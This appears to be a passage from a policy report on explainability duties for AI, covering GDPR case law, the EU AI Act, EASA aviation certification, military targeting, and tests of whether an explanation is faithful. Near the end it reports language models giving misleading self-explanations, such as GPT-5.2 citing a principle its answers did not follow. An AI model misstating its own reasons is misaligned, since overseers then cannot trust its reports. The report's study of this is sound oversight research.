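In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation, mainly so that they can contest the decision. The explanation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, concisely and intelligibly, so that they can understand which of their data the system used. Sending only a complex formula, such as an algorithm, does not satisfy this duty. Neither does a detailed description of every step, because most people could not use it. A company also cannot avoid explaining a decision by arguing that its system is too complicated.

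The judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept, for example, an explanation that told CK how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result.

For AI systems, the most demanding words in the judgment are "actually applied", because they require the explanation to be faithful to what the model did. A clear, plausible account that the model did not follow would fail. The person who receives the explanation usually cannot tell whether it is faithful, and CK noticed a problem only because her good score did not fit the refusal.

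Under the ruling on trade secrets, a company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot deny access in every case that involves a trade secret. In a dispute, a court's expert can therefore still use the formula to check whether the explanation is true.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's software approves any loan application that scores at least 600 points. One applicant scores 550:

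| Item | Applicant's details | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | Same for everyone | 520 |
| Net monthly income | €2,000 | +200 |
| Monthly repayments on other loans | €450 | −90 |
| Missed payments in the past year | 2 | −60 |
| District of residence | Higher-risk group | −20 |
| **Total** | | **550** |

An explanation would fail if the bank wrote only that "a statistical model assessed several socio-demographic and financial factors", because the applicant could not tell which of her data the model had used or what to dispute. With only four factors, the table itself would be a reasonable explanation. But a real model can have hundreds of inputs that affect one another, so a printout of its formula would fail too.

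An explanation that could pass would show her that the bank used her income, repayments, missed payments and district, and that she scored 550 when she needed 600. It would also show that she would have scored 610 without the missed payments, or 600 with monthly repayments of €200. If she can prove that one missed payment was the bank's mistake, she can also learn that correcting it would raise her score only to 580, so she would need another argument as well.

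A letter that mentioned only the missed payments would be accurate but would probably fail, since she would not find out that the bank had used her address. The bank must also calculate the alternatives with the model it used to refuse her, because a simplified copy might give different answers.

### Whether the explanation helps the applicant

Scholars first disagreed about whether the right to an explanation existed. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) argued that the GDPR entitled people only to general information about how a system works. The 2025 judgment rejected that view but did not settle whether the right is of much use.

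Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, doubted that it would be. They argued that most people lack the time, money and expertise to use such individual rights, and that explanations could give a false sense of protection. They put more hope in measures that work without a complaint, such as impact assessments and certification. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2018) were more optimistic in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get the result they wanted, which could help them understand a decision, contest it or do better next time. The judges' suggestion in CK's case closely resembles this proposal.

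Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) criticised such explanations in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. A change in the data may not correspond to anything a person can do, and an action that improves one factor may worsen another. For instance, the loan applicant could cut her repayments by working fewer hours for an employer who lends her money, but this would also reduce her income. The company also chooses which of many possible changes to mention.

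The optimists have the better case when the problem is a factual mistake, because the applicant knows her own payment history better than the bank does. Discrimination is harder for her to detect. She can see that her district lowered her score by 20 points, but not whether the deduction falls mostly on one ethnic group. Finding that out requires comparing many applicants, which is the kind of work Edwards and Veale wanted regulators and auditors to do.

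### Five abilities under the AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) regulates the system as well as the decision. Its strictest requirements short of a ban apply to high-risk systems, which include those used for purposes such as credit scoring and recruitment (Annex III) and in products such as medical devices (Annex I). Under Article 14, the provider, which develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The deployer, which uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

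Under the amended *Article 14*, which the European Commission publishes online, the system must enable these people to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The people overseeing an AI system must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. A loan officer might need to know that the developers tested the model mainly on salaried employees and that it often misjudges the self-employed. Test results would show this better than an explanation of one refused application.

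Staff must be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, because a training course could make them aware of it without stopping them from approving everything. Experiments are needed to test whether they resist it in practice.

The EU AI Act's requirement closest to explainability is that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly. At a minimum, a loan officer must know whether a score of 80 means an 80% chance of repayment or a rank among applicants. The Act lists the available interpretation tools and methods as an example of what to take into account, but it does not require a provider to explain every output in terms of the model's inner workings.

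Staff must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system. An explanation can give them a reason to do so, but a loan officer who needs three signatures to overrule a score will rarely try.

Finally, they must be able to intervene or bring the system to a halt in a safe state. For a bank, that could mean sending pending applications to staff instead of refusing them automatically.

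Remote biometric identification also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, although the law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

### Information for the deployer and the person affected

Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions that cover matters such as accuracy, known risks and oversight measures. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* identifies the points where explanation techniques are directly relevant, including information that helps explain or interpret an output. Article 13 requires these points only "where applicable", so clear instructions and good test data could satisfy much of it without an explanation of each decision.

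The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people significantly and adversely affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most Annex III uses and, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, applies even when the decision is not solely automated. If a loan officer weighed the score against other evidence, the bank would have to explain both the score's role and the main grounds for refusal.

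The consumer federation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the practical effect is likely to be limited because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it is likely to be most useful where a human really did decide.

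### When the rules apply, and the military exclusion

Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered through Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If those systems are intended for public authorities, their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

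It is less clear when Article 86 applies. The amendments did not postpone it, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it depends on the classification of high-risk systems, which does not apply to Annex III uses until December 2027, and the exemption for older systems appears to cover Article 86 too. Until a court or the Commission clarifies this, someone refused a loan by software has a firmer basis for requesting an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR.

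The AI Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same image-recognition software to an army and a police force, the Act can cover the police's use but not the army's. A defence ministry could adopt the five abilities in Article 14 as a purchasing standard for a system like Maven, but the Act does not require it to.

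## How aviation regulators make explainability checkable

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer must convince an aviation authority that the design, including the software, is safe. Authorities now also have to judge software that learned from examples. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded by dividing "explainable" into separate objectives, most specific enough for an inspector to check. Other fields could borrow much of this work, but some of it depends on conditions unique to civil aviation.

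### Why testing is not enough

A failure that would destroy a large aeroplane must happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. The most direct way to show this would be to fly enough hours to measure the failure rate.

Suppose failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of flying T hours without a failure is then e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, testers need a failure-free run so long that a system with rate λ would have only a 5% chance of completing it:

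e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For a rate of one in a billion, T is about three billion hours, or 340,000 years of continuous flight for a single aircraft. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying continuously would need 340 years. If engineers changed the software during that time, they would in principle have to start again.

The same formula gives more manageable numbers for less serious failures:

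| Worst effect of a failure | Usual limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Usual software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | A |
| Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or a few serious injuries | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | B |
| Major: a significant loss of safety margin or extra work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | C |

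A hundred aircraft flying continuously would log 300,000 hours in about four months. Testing can therefore supply much of the evidence about major failures, but very little about catastrophic ones.

### Tracing code to requirements

Authorities cannot test the software for long enough, so they also examine how the manufacturer developed it. The main standard for this is DO-178C, published in 2011 by the American standards body RTCA. It sets the levels in the table's last column, and it demands more of the developer when a possible failure would be more severe.

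Suppose a system must warn the crew if the aircraft descends below 500 feet with its wheels up. The engineers break this down into detailed requirements, such as how often the software reads the altitude, then write code for each one and derive tests from the requirements. An inspector can pick a line of code and ask which requirement it implements, or pick a requirement and ask which test covers it. If the tests never run some part of the code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code does something no requirement calls for.

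A trained network breaks this chain. The program that runs it may be a short loop of arithmetic in which every line traces to a requirement, and processing a single photograph executes nearly all of it. But the same loop would run just as well with weights that detect lakes instead of runways. The network's behaviour depends on the weights, and no engineer wrote a requirement for any of them. The engineers used machine learning because they could not break "find the runway" down into instructions for each point of the image.

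In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that a learned model's behaviour may be difficult to describe fully by breaking down requirements, and observes that this behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process that produced it. An inspector who wants to know why the software behaves as it does therefore has to look at the data as well as the code.

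### Levels of assistance and autonomy

EASA set out its approach in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, Issue 2 of its AI concept paper, in March 2024. The paper is guidance for manufacturers that expect to seek approval, and has no binding force of its own. It classifies systems by how they divide the work with the person using them:

| Level | Division of work | Explanation the user needs |
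|---|---|---|
| 1A | The system gathers or analyses information | Nothing beyond existing rules on interfaces |
| 1B | The system also helps the user choose what to do | Enough to support the user's decision |
| 2A | The system performs agreed tasks under the user's oversight | Enough to cooperate, without overloading the user |
| 2B | The system and the user share and reassign tasks as they go | Enough to work out a common plan |
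| 3A | The system decides and acts, and a person can step in | Enough to know when to override it |
| 3B | The system decides and acts without supervision | None during operation, because there is no user |

At Level 1 the user takes every action. At Level 2 the system can select and carry out actions, but the user can override it at any time and remains accountable for the operation. The concept paper leaves the question of who is accountable at Level 3 to later guidance.

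EASA treats the severity of a possible failure separately from these levels, and sets a limit that matches the arithmetic above. For models trained on labelled examples, it will initially accept only applications whose machine-learning parts stay below software levels A and B. For models trained on unlabelled data, it will accept only level D, where a failure has minor effects. EASA says methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels do not exist yet. For now, then, a good explanation will not get a neural network approved for a task in which an error could destroy an airliner.

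### Learning assurance

For the parts of a system that learn, the concept paper replaces the chain from requirement to code with "learning assurance". Learning assurance is planned, systematic work to show that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on data it has not seen.

Engineers often draw ordinary software development as a V, which runs down from the requirements to the code and back up through the tests. EASA draws machine learning development as a W because the developers verify the model twice. They write the requirements, prepare the data, train the model and test it. They then convert it into the form that will run on the aircraft's computer and test it again, because conversion can change the results, for example by rounding the weights to save memory. Near the end, they also check whether the data and the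 tests were suitable.

The developers define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the model has to work, by setting a range for each parameter, such as altitude, weather and image brightness. The limits can depend on one another, so a system might accept a greater distance in clear air than in haze. The developers have to show that their data cover the whole domain, including unusual combinations. They also record where the data came from and how they were labelled and processed. An inspector can trace a requirement to a set of images and a test result, though no longer to a line of code.

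The training data must also be separate from the final test data. How strictly this rule applies depends on the stakes, and the paper may allow some overlap in low-risk applications. Developers must estimate how much worse the model could perform on new data than on the data they used, and check that estimate against the test set. They also examine whether small changes to the input or the training data alter the results.

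EASA considers explanations impractical without this groundwork. That seems right, because explaining clearly how an unreliable model reached its answer does not make the answer safe to use. EASA also accepts that developers may not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough, in which case they must consider an additional layer of protection against the remaining risk.

### Explanations for engineers and investigators

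The concept paper distinguishes two groups who need explanations. Engineers, certifiers and investigators need detail about how the model works, and usually have time to study it. Pilots and air traffic controllers need information that helps them do their jobs.

For the first group, the manufacturer must list who needs an explanation, what expertise they have and what they need it for. It then chooses methods that explain either the model as a whole or a particular output. These explanations should at least show how inputs lead to outputs, expose any remaining bias and help rule out unintended behaviour.

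Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes a fault that engineers need to find. A neural network for detecting aircraft mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images showed the Robinson R66, whose rotor sits on a roughly cone-shaped pylon. Engineers who know this can add pictures of cones and of other helicopters to the training set. A pilot in flight needs to know that the object ahead might not be an aircraft, but doesn't need to know the history of the training set.

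Several other objectives in this group concern equipment. The system must indicate a confidence level for its output and monitor whether its inputs and outputs stay within the limits set during development. It must also be possible to record the inputs, the outputs and the user's interactions, so that accident investigators can reconstruct what happened. An inspector can check these requirements without understanding what any individual weight in the model does.

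### Explanations for the crew

For pilots and other users, the manufacturer goes through the system's outputs and decides what explanation each one needs. EASA then sets objectives for the explanations themselves:

| Quality | Objective | Guidance on meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | The explanation is clear and unambiguous | Users perceive it correctly, understand it in the context of their task and can act on it |
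| Relevance | Users can judge from it whether a decision or action is appropriate | It may cover the system's goal, the factors it weighed, its data sources and any trade-offs |
| Level of detail | The detail suits the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's trust in the system | Explanations are short when time is short, and users may be able to adjust them |
| Timing | The explanation comes when the user needs it, with more available on request | Designers decide what to provide in training, and what before, during and after an action |
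| Validity | The explanation is valid for each relevant output | None |
| Warning | Users learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to respond | A related objective calls for training and procedures for handling the system's warnings |

The relevance objective is the most useful one for other fields. It requires that an explanation let the user assess a decision, much as Australia proposed in Geneva. A list of reasonable-sounding factors fails this test if it would read the same for a good decision and a bad one.

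The concept paper recognises that an explanation can arrive too late or at a bad moment. If a system is about to lower the landing gear, the crew should know beforehand, because lowering it changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, an explanation may be useful only afterwards. Training can supply part of the explanation in advance, since pilots who know how a system usually behaves can often work out why it did something. This knowledge would also satisfy the more modest reading of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition.

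The guidance on detail suggests that users who trust a system may accept a shorter explanation, while those with little trust may want more. If designers follow these preferences, the users least inclined to check the system will get the least information for checking it. The objective does not require designers to follow them, and they could instead adjust the detail to the system's proven reliability.

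The largest gap in the concept paper is that it gives no method for showing that an explanation is valid. Validity is close to faithfulness, which the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment also requires. A manufacturer can document when an explanation appears and test with pilots whether it is clear, but neither would reveal that the explanation was wrong.

### Finding a runway

EASA applies many of the objectives to a landing aid from the Swiss company Daedalean. The system uses a camera on the nose of a small aircraft to detect a runway, and shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path. It is for use in daytime and good visibility, on hard-surfaced runways. It counts as Level 1A because it only supplies information and the pilot does the flying.

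The system works in several steps:

1. Ordinary software prepares the camera image.
2. A neural network finds the runway, and the system cuts out the part of the image that contains it.
3. The network locates the runway's corners in that smaller picture.
4. Ordinary software calculates the aircraft's position relative to the runway and smooths the result over successive images.
5. The display shows how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the approach path, and how far above or below it.

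The operational design domain covers altitude, approach angle, sideways position, distance from the runway, time of day, weather, and the brightness and contrast of the image. People marked the four corners of the runway in every training image. Separate groups prepared the training and test data, and the developers made sure the test set included runways that were not in the training set. Otherwise the network could have done well by memorising particular airports.

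The engineers then examined which parts of an image most affected the network's output. This could show that the network relied on a nearby building, or on markings that only some runways have. They also calculated how errors in the runway's corner positions would affect the aircraft's estimated position. For example, if the software judged distance only by the runway's apparent width, drawing the runway 10% too narrow would make the aircraft seem about 11% farther away.

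The prototype display shows the pilot an enlarged picture of the runway, marked with the corners the system has detected. If these are well off the real corners, the pilot can see that the guidance is unreliable without knowing anything about neural networks, so the display satisfies the relevance objective well. The display is also faithful to part of the process, because the software calculates the guidance from those same corners. It does not explain why the network placed them there, but the pilot doesn't need to know that during a landing.

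The display has limits as an explanation. A pilot busy with the approach may miss a small error, and the corners could fit neatly around the wrong runway. Experiments are needed to determine whether pilots notice such problems.

For validity, the worked example cites the system's estimates of its own uncertainty, which cover both noise in the image, such as haze, and scenes unlike those in the network's training data. An uncertainty estimate helps the pilot judge how far to trust the guidance, but it doesn't show that an explanation is true. The corner display is better evidence of validity because the design links it to the result.

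If the system detects an unfamiliar kind of image or its estimated uncertainty is high, it disables its outputs and the pilot lands without it. This is safe only because the pilot can already see the runway and knows how to land unaided. The system also records its inputs and outputs, and engineers can compare its position estimates with satellite navigation and, where available, the airport's radio landing system.

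The example is not an approval. According to EASA, the project reports did not include all the requirements a real assessment would need, and the flight tests ran on uncertified computer hardware. The agency also thinks the system could contribute to hazardous failures. On a large aeroplane, that would normally require software level B, which EASA does not yet accept for machine learning, although the rules for small aircraft can allow a lower level.

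### Where the rules stand in 2026

EASA has begun to turn this guidance into regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which its consultation page describes as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include transparency (Article 13) and human oversight (Article 14). Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, quotes the aim as AI systems that are "both technically reliable and operationally understandable".

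The proposal contains general standards for systems that assist people or work with them. A second proposal is meant to apply these standards to particular areas of aviation. The consultation closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments by 10 September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). Until final rules are in force, a manufacturer has to agree on the requirements with the agency for each project, using the concept paper as a starting point.

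On 3 June 2026 the agency also released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, with comments invited until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the new version adds Level 3 systems, whose user may be far away or absent. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. EASA's September conference paper also lists a Level 0 for software that processes information without interacting with a user or affecting decisions.

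Manufacturers also need an agreed technical standard. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been drafting one for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. It is meant to give developers and authorities a common process for machine-learned software, as DO-178C does for conventional code. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA described the standard as unfinished and left several methods of compliance to be refined as the drafting progressed. A manufacturer that wants to rely on the standard should check that the final version is out and that the authority accepts it, because publication alone does not make a standard an approved route to certification.

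The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in use and may no longer match the evidence behind its approval. The FAA wants to introduce AI step by step, gaining experience in lower-risk uses first. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, agreed in June 2026 on regular leadership reviews of certification and cockpit automation.

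In its roadmap, the FAA warns against treating AI as a person, while EASA, in its concept paper, expects AI systems to "soon become teammates". The FAA's wording is safer where responsibility is at issue, because software, unlike a human teammate, cannot answer for a mistake. The difference is smaller in practice because EASA also keeps the human user accountable up to Level 2.

The public record contains more guidance than approvals. EASA's AI Roadmap 2.0 (2023) reported that certification projects were already applying the agency's concept papers through special conditions, which are requirements written for a design that existing rules do not fully cover. Such a project may still fail or change. The agency's September 2026 conference paper describes AI assistance for aircrew as something industry is exploring, and the recent results it lists are guidance, proposed rules and research. An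 approval may still exist, particularly for a minor function. If a supplier says its machine-learning product is certified, the buyer should ask which function the certificate covers and at what software level.

### What carries over to weapons

EASA's rules do not apply to military aircraft, but a defence ministry could adopt many of their objectives for a targeting system. It could require the developer to define the conditions in which the software works and to decide, for each output, what the operator needs to know and when. As with the runway corners, the display could also mark the features that the software actually used to choose the label.

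The levels are less suitable for targeting software. Software that only draws a box around a truck might count as Level 1A, which requires no explanation beyond the ordinary rules for interfaces. If it recommends the truck as a target, it belongs at Level 1B, and the officer needs enough information to judge the recommendation. On a busy screen, the two may differ little in practice. A ministry that borrows the scale should therefore classify the software by how officers use it, as the Court of Justice did with SCHUFA's credit scores.

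Civil aviation also benefits from fairly stable operating conditions. Runways have standard shapes and markings, and nobody disguises them to mislead a landing aid. In combat, if an enemy disguises a rocket launcher as a delivery van, a monitor that flags unfamiliar images may not flag it. Switching the software off is also harder in combat if officers have no other way to identify a target in time. An army that wants to be able to switch it off has to keep a backup method available and train people to use it.

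Errors are also easier to measure in aviation than in military targeting. Engineers know where a runway is and can compare the system's estimate with other instruments on every flight. After a strike, the attacking side may never learn whether the truck it hit was military. Civil accident investigators normally publish their findings, so a fault found in one country can lead to repairs in others. Armed forces often classify comparable reports. Without reliable records of past errors, confidence figures and explanations are hard to check.

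The civil certifier also neither builds nor flies the aircraft. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, by contrast, each state reviews its own new weapons, and no outside body has to approve the review. A defence ministry can still partly separate its regulators from the people they oversee. Britain set up its Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to regulate the airworthiness of military aircraft, after an inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod patrol aircraft and its 14 crew over Afghanistan criticised how the ministry had managed safety. A ministry that wanted similar scrutiny of targeting software would have to give some office access to the test data and the power to refuse approval.

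## Turning a legal duty into a test for an explanation

Engineers cannot test an explanation against words such as "meaningful" or "adequately". Kwik (2026), in *Risks to IHL Compliance*, describes how hard it is to turn abstract legal norms into specifications for military AI, partly because many of the people involved lack legal expertise. Developers may then build features that break the law, and reviewers may overlook what matters. An assessor can close much of this gap in four steps:

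1. Decide which task the duty concerns: foreseeing effects before use, judging an individual case, intervening in time, or accounting for the result afterwards.
2. Name the person who has the task and the time available.
3. Write down the question that the explanation must answer for that person.
4. Set a pass mark before testing the explanation.

### Sorting duties into tasks

| Task | Examples of duties | What the person decides |
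|---|---|---|
| Foresee effects before use | Reviewing a new weapon, estimating civilian harm | Whether to use the system, and within what limits |
| Judge the individual case | Verifying a target, reviewing an automated refusal | Whether to accept this output |
| Intervene in time | Cancelling an attack, halting a high-risk system | Whether to stop or override the system |
| Account for the result afterwards | Explaining a refusal to the applicant, investigating an accident | What caused the result and who answers for it |

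A duty that covers more than one task needs a separate test for each. A report on thousands of trucks can help a commander foresee how often the software will be wrong, but it doesn't show the officer whether the label on the screen is wrong.

The four tasks build on two attempts to make meaningful human control concrete. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) compared proposals from 2013 to 2021 and found five common elements: awareness, weaponeering, context control, prediction and accountability. Awareness means understanding the weapon, its surroundings and how they affect each other. Weaponeering means choosing whether to use the weapon. Context control means limiting the weapon's targets, area or running time, or keeping it connected to a person who can intervene, although scholars disagree about whether that connection is always necessary.

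These elements follow the order of a military operation. A commander who understands the weapon and the area can choose suitable limits, and both the understanding and the limits make the effects easier to predict. If something goes wrong, the commander's knowledge and choices together provide grounds for holding them responsible. Kwik notes that tighter limits can make up for poor understanding. For example, a commander who doesn't know how the software treats buses could use it only where there are no buses.

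Kwik's scheme focuses on the person who decides to deploy a weapon, and it covers only the operation itself. The four tasks also cover weapons reviewers, bank staff and refused applicants, who need different information. They treat accountability separately from the rest. Kwik expects accountability to follow once the earlier elements are in place, but a well-informed commander may leave no record of what the software displayed.

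Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *Filling the Empty Box*, begin with the reasons for having a human in control. That person must stop malfunctions from harming civilians, must be someone a court can hold responsible, and must make the decisions about people's lives as a moral agent. Because a missile shield and a drone over a city call for different kinds of control, they reject a single formula. They propose "if-then" rules that set the level of control according to what the weapon's mission is, where it operates and how it works. Their levels adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

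| Level | Who does what | Where they would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a human chooses one | Everywhere |
| L3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve it | Planned targets, or places without civilians |
| L4 | A program selects and attacks, and a human can override it | Defence against objects such as incoming rockets |
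| L5 | A program selects and attacks without further human involvement | Almost nowhere |

*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) makes L1 and L2 the default for any weapon unless states have agreed on an exception. Software that learned its behaviour from examples can make a weapon less predictable, which is a further reason for strict control.

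Amoroso and Tamburrini's model determines how much control a person must have. An assessor has to settle that before using the four-step test to judge whether an explanation gives the person enough information to exercise that control. If a rule requires a human to choose the target, no explanation of the machine's choice will satisfy it. Amoroso and Tamburrini also want autonomous weapons to provide understandable information about how they process data and to explain why they suggest each attack. The four-step test is less demanding on this point, because an assessor can accept a test record or a clear camera picture instead if that answers the question better.

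### Writing the question

Sometimes there is no time to use an explanation. Wood (2024) points out in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that if a weapon operates without supervision, nobody can use its explanations during the operation. The commander must then foresee the weapon's effects before launch.

A good question is about a fact that could change the person's decision. "How does the software work?" is too broad for the officer, because it is unclear which answer would justify a refusal. "Did the label depend on something that a civilian truck could also have?" is better, because a yes is a reason to look again. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) is a useful source of further questions about a system's reasons, its capabilities and limitations, its ability to handle the current situation, how it might err and how uncertain it is.

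### Measuring faithfulness

Testers measure an explanation's faithfulness by changing the factor it cites and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to language models. Google's Gemma 3 27B had misread a short program, stating that a function returned random numbers from 2 to 9 when the true range was 2 to 11. One possible explanation was that the names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", had misled the model. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the error rate fell from 26 in 30 responses to 1 in 30.

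effect of the change = | error rate before − error rate after | = 26/30 − 1/30 = 83 percentage points

The same formula works for any output, such as a label on a truck. For their test questions, Karvonen and colleagues counted a change as effective if it moved the rate by at least 50 points and ineffective if it moved the rate by 15 or less.

A large effect is not conclusive, because the edit may have changed something else. Testers should therefore also change something the explanation doesn't name and check that this makes little difference. The method identifies causes in the input but does not show how the model processed them.

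### Measuring usefulness for prediction

Usefulness for prediction is how much better people foresee a system's output on new inputs with the explanation than without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a procedure with two phases. The predictor first sees an input, the system's answer and a second input, and predicts the system's answer to the second. The predictor then receives an explanation of the first answer and predicts again. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, calculate the benefit as follows:

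gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it

normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without it)

If officers correctly predict 70 of 100 labels without explanations and 79 with them, the gain is 9 percentage points. The normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.3, so the explanations removed 30% of the errors. A negative result would mean that the explanations misled the officers.

Mayne and colleagues applied this to 18 language models, using 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients with slightly different symptoms. The models' explanations of their own answers removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the second case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures.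 When the researchers swapped the men and women, its answer was to swerve into the men. A model can have a good average and still give misleading explanations like this one, so a pass mark should also limit their share.

The predictors in that experiment were other language models, but a legal test needs people with the same training as the person named in step two. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used human participants as well as language models, and treats this kind of prediction as a special case of faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues also use the gain to measure faithfulness, but it is safer to test prediction and faithfulness separately. Suppose an explanation attributes the software's output to a gun barrel when the software is responding to muddy tracks. Officers who believe it will predict well as long as armed trucks leave muddy tracks, and badly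 once the trucks drive on tarmac. Conversely, a printout of every weight would be faithful but wouldn't help anyone predict what the software will do.

The new inputs must therefore include cases where the usual clues don't occur together. They should also be realistic. Mayne and colleagues used real records that differed in at most two features, because artificial changes can produce medically impossible patients.

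The comparison without an explanation matters because an explanation can look informative but add nothing. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor three tools that read a model's internal activity. None of the tools improved its predictions over reading the model's conversation alone.

### Measuring relevance and timeliness

An explanation is relevant if it helps answer the legal question. To measure relevance, a legal adviser can prepare pairs of similar cases that require different decisions, such as a truck carrying a gun and one carrying a pipe. Testers then show people only the explanations for the two cases and ask which case calls for a refusal.

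relevance = pairs answered correctly / all pairs

Wood recounts an example by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which two maps showed which parts of a photograph of a dog supported the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". The maps looked almost the same, so a person who saw only them would identify the absurd label little more often than by guessing, which would be right about 50% of the time.

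An explanation is timely if the person can still act on it:

time to display + time to read + time to act ≤ time remaining

Testers should measure these times under a realistic workload and use a figure that 95% of operators can meet, since many operators would be slower than the average.

### Setting the pass mark

The laws on targeting, automated decisions and high-risk AI set no numerical pass mark for these properties. The organisation has to choose one and justify it, with a stricter mark where an error could kill. It should choose the mark before seeing the results, or it may be tempted to pick whatever the product achieved.

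If testers check 60 representative explanations and find none misleading, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% are misleading. To lower that limit to 1%, they need to check about 300 and again find none misleading. The organisation should not average the scores for the four properties, because a faithful explanation is of no use to the officer if it arrives too late.

### The truck in four steps

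An officer who can only approve or reject the yellow box works at L3. If the software has just spotted the truck on a public road, Amoroso and Tamburrini would require at least L2, and an explanation would not change that. But existing law does not adopt their levels, so the assessor still has to test the explanation. The times and pass marks below are only illustrations.

| Task | Person and time | Question | Pass mark |
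|---|---|---|---|
| Foresee | Commander, two days | Which vehicles will the software get wrong, and in what conditions? | Explanations remove at least 30% of commanders' prediction errors |
| Judge | Officer, four minutes | Did the label depend on something that a civilian truck could also have? | Removing the named feature changes the label at least 50 points more often than removing another part |
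| Intervene | Officer, 20 seconds | Has the reason for the label disappeared? | 95% of officers can read the warning and abort in time |
| Account | Investigator, several months | Why did this version of the software label this truck, and what did the officer see? | An independent team can reproduce the label and the explanation from the records |

Suppose the explanation for a truck's military label is its gun barrel. Testers take 200 pictures with the same explanation and edit out the barrel, and the military label disappears in 168 of them. When they instead remove a patch of similar size from another part of the truck, the label disappears in 10. The difference is 84% − 5% = 79 percentage points, so the explanation passes the faithfulness test. Because edited pictures can be unnatural in ways that affect the network's output, the testers should also try real photographs of similar trucks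 without guns.

The explanation appears after 2 seconds, and 95% of officers can read it within 15 seconds and reject the target within another 3. The total of 20 seconds is fast enough for judging the case, which allows four minutes. But if the officer must instead abort a missile already in flight, and aborting takes 8 seconds, the total is 25 seconds and the officer has only 20. The same explanation is therefore too slow for intervention, and the officer would need a shorter one, such as a warning that the barrel is no longer visible.

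Even an explanation that passes every test cannot show who is in the truck, so the officer still needs other evidence before approving the attack.

### Whether a good record is enough

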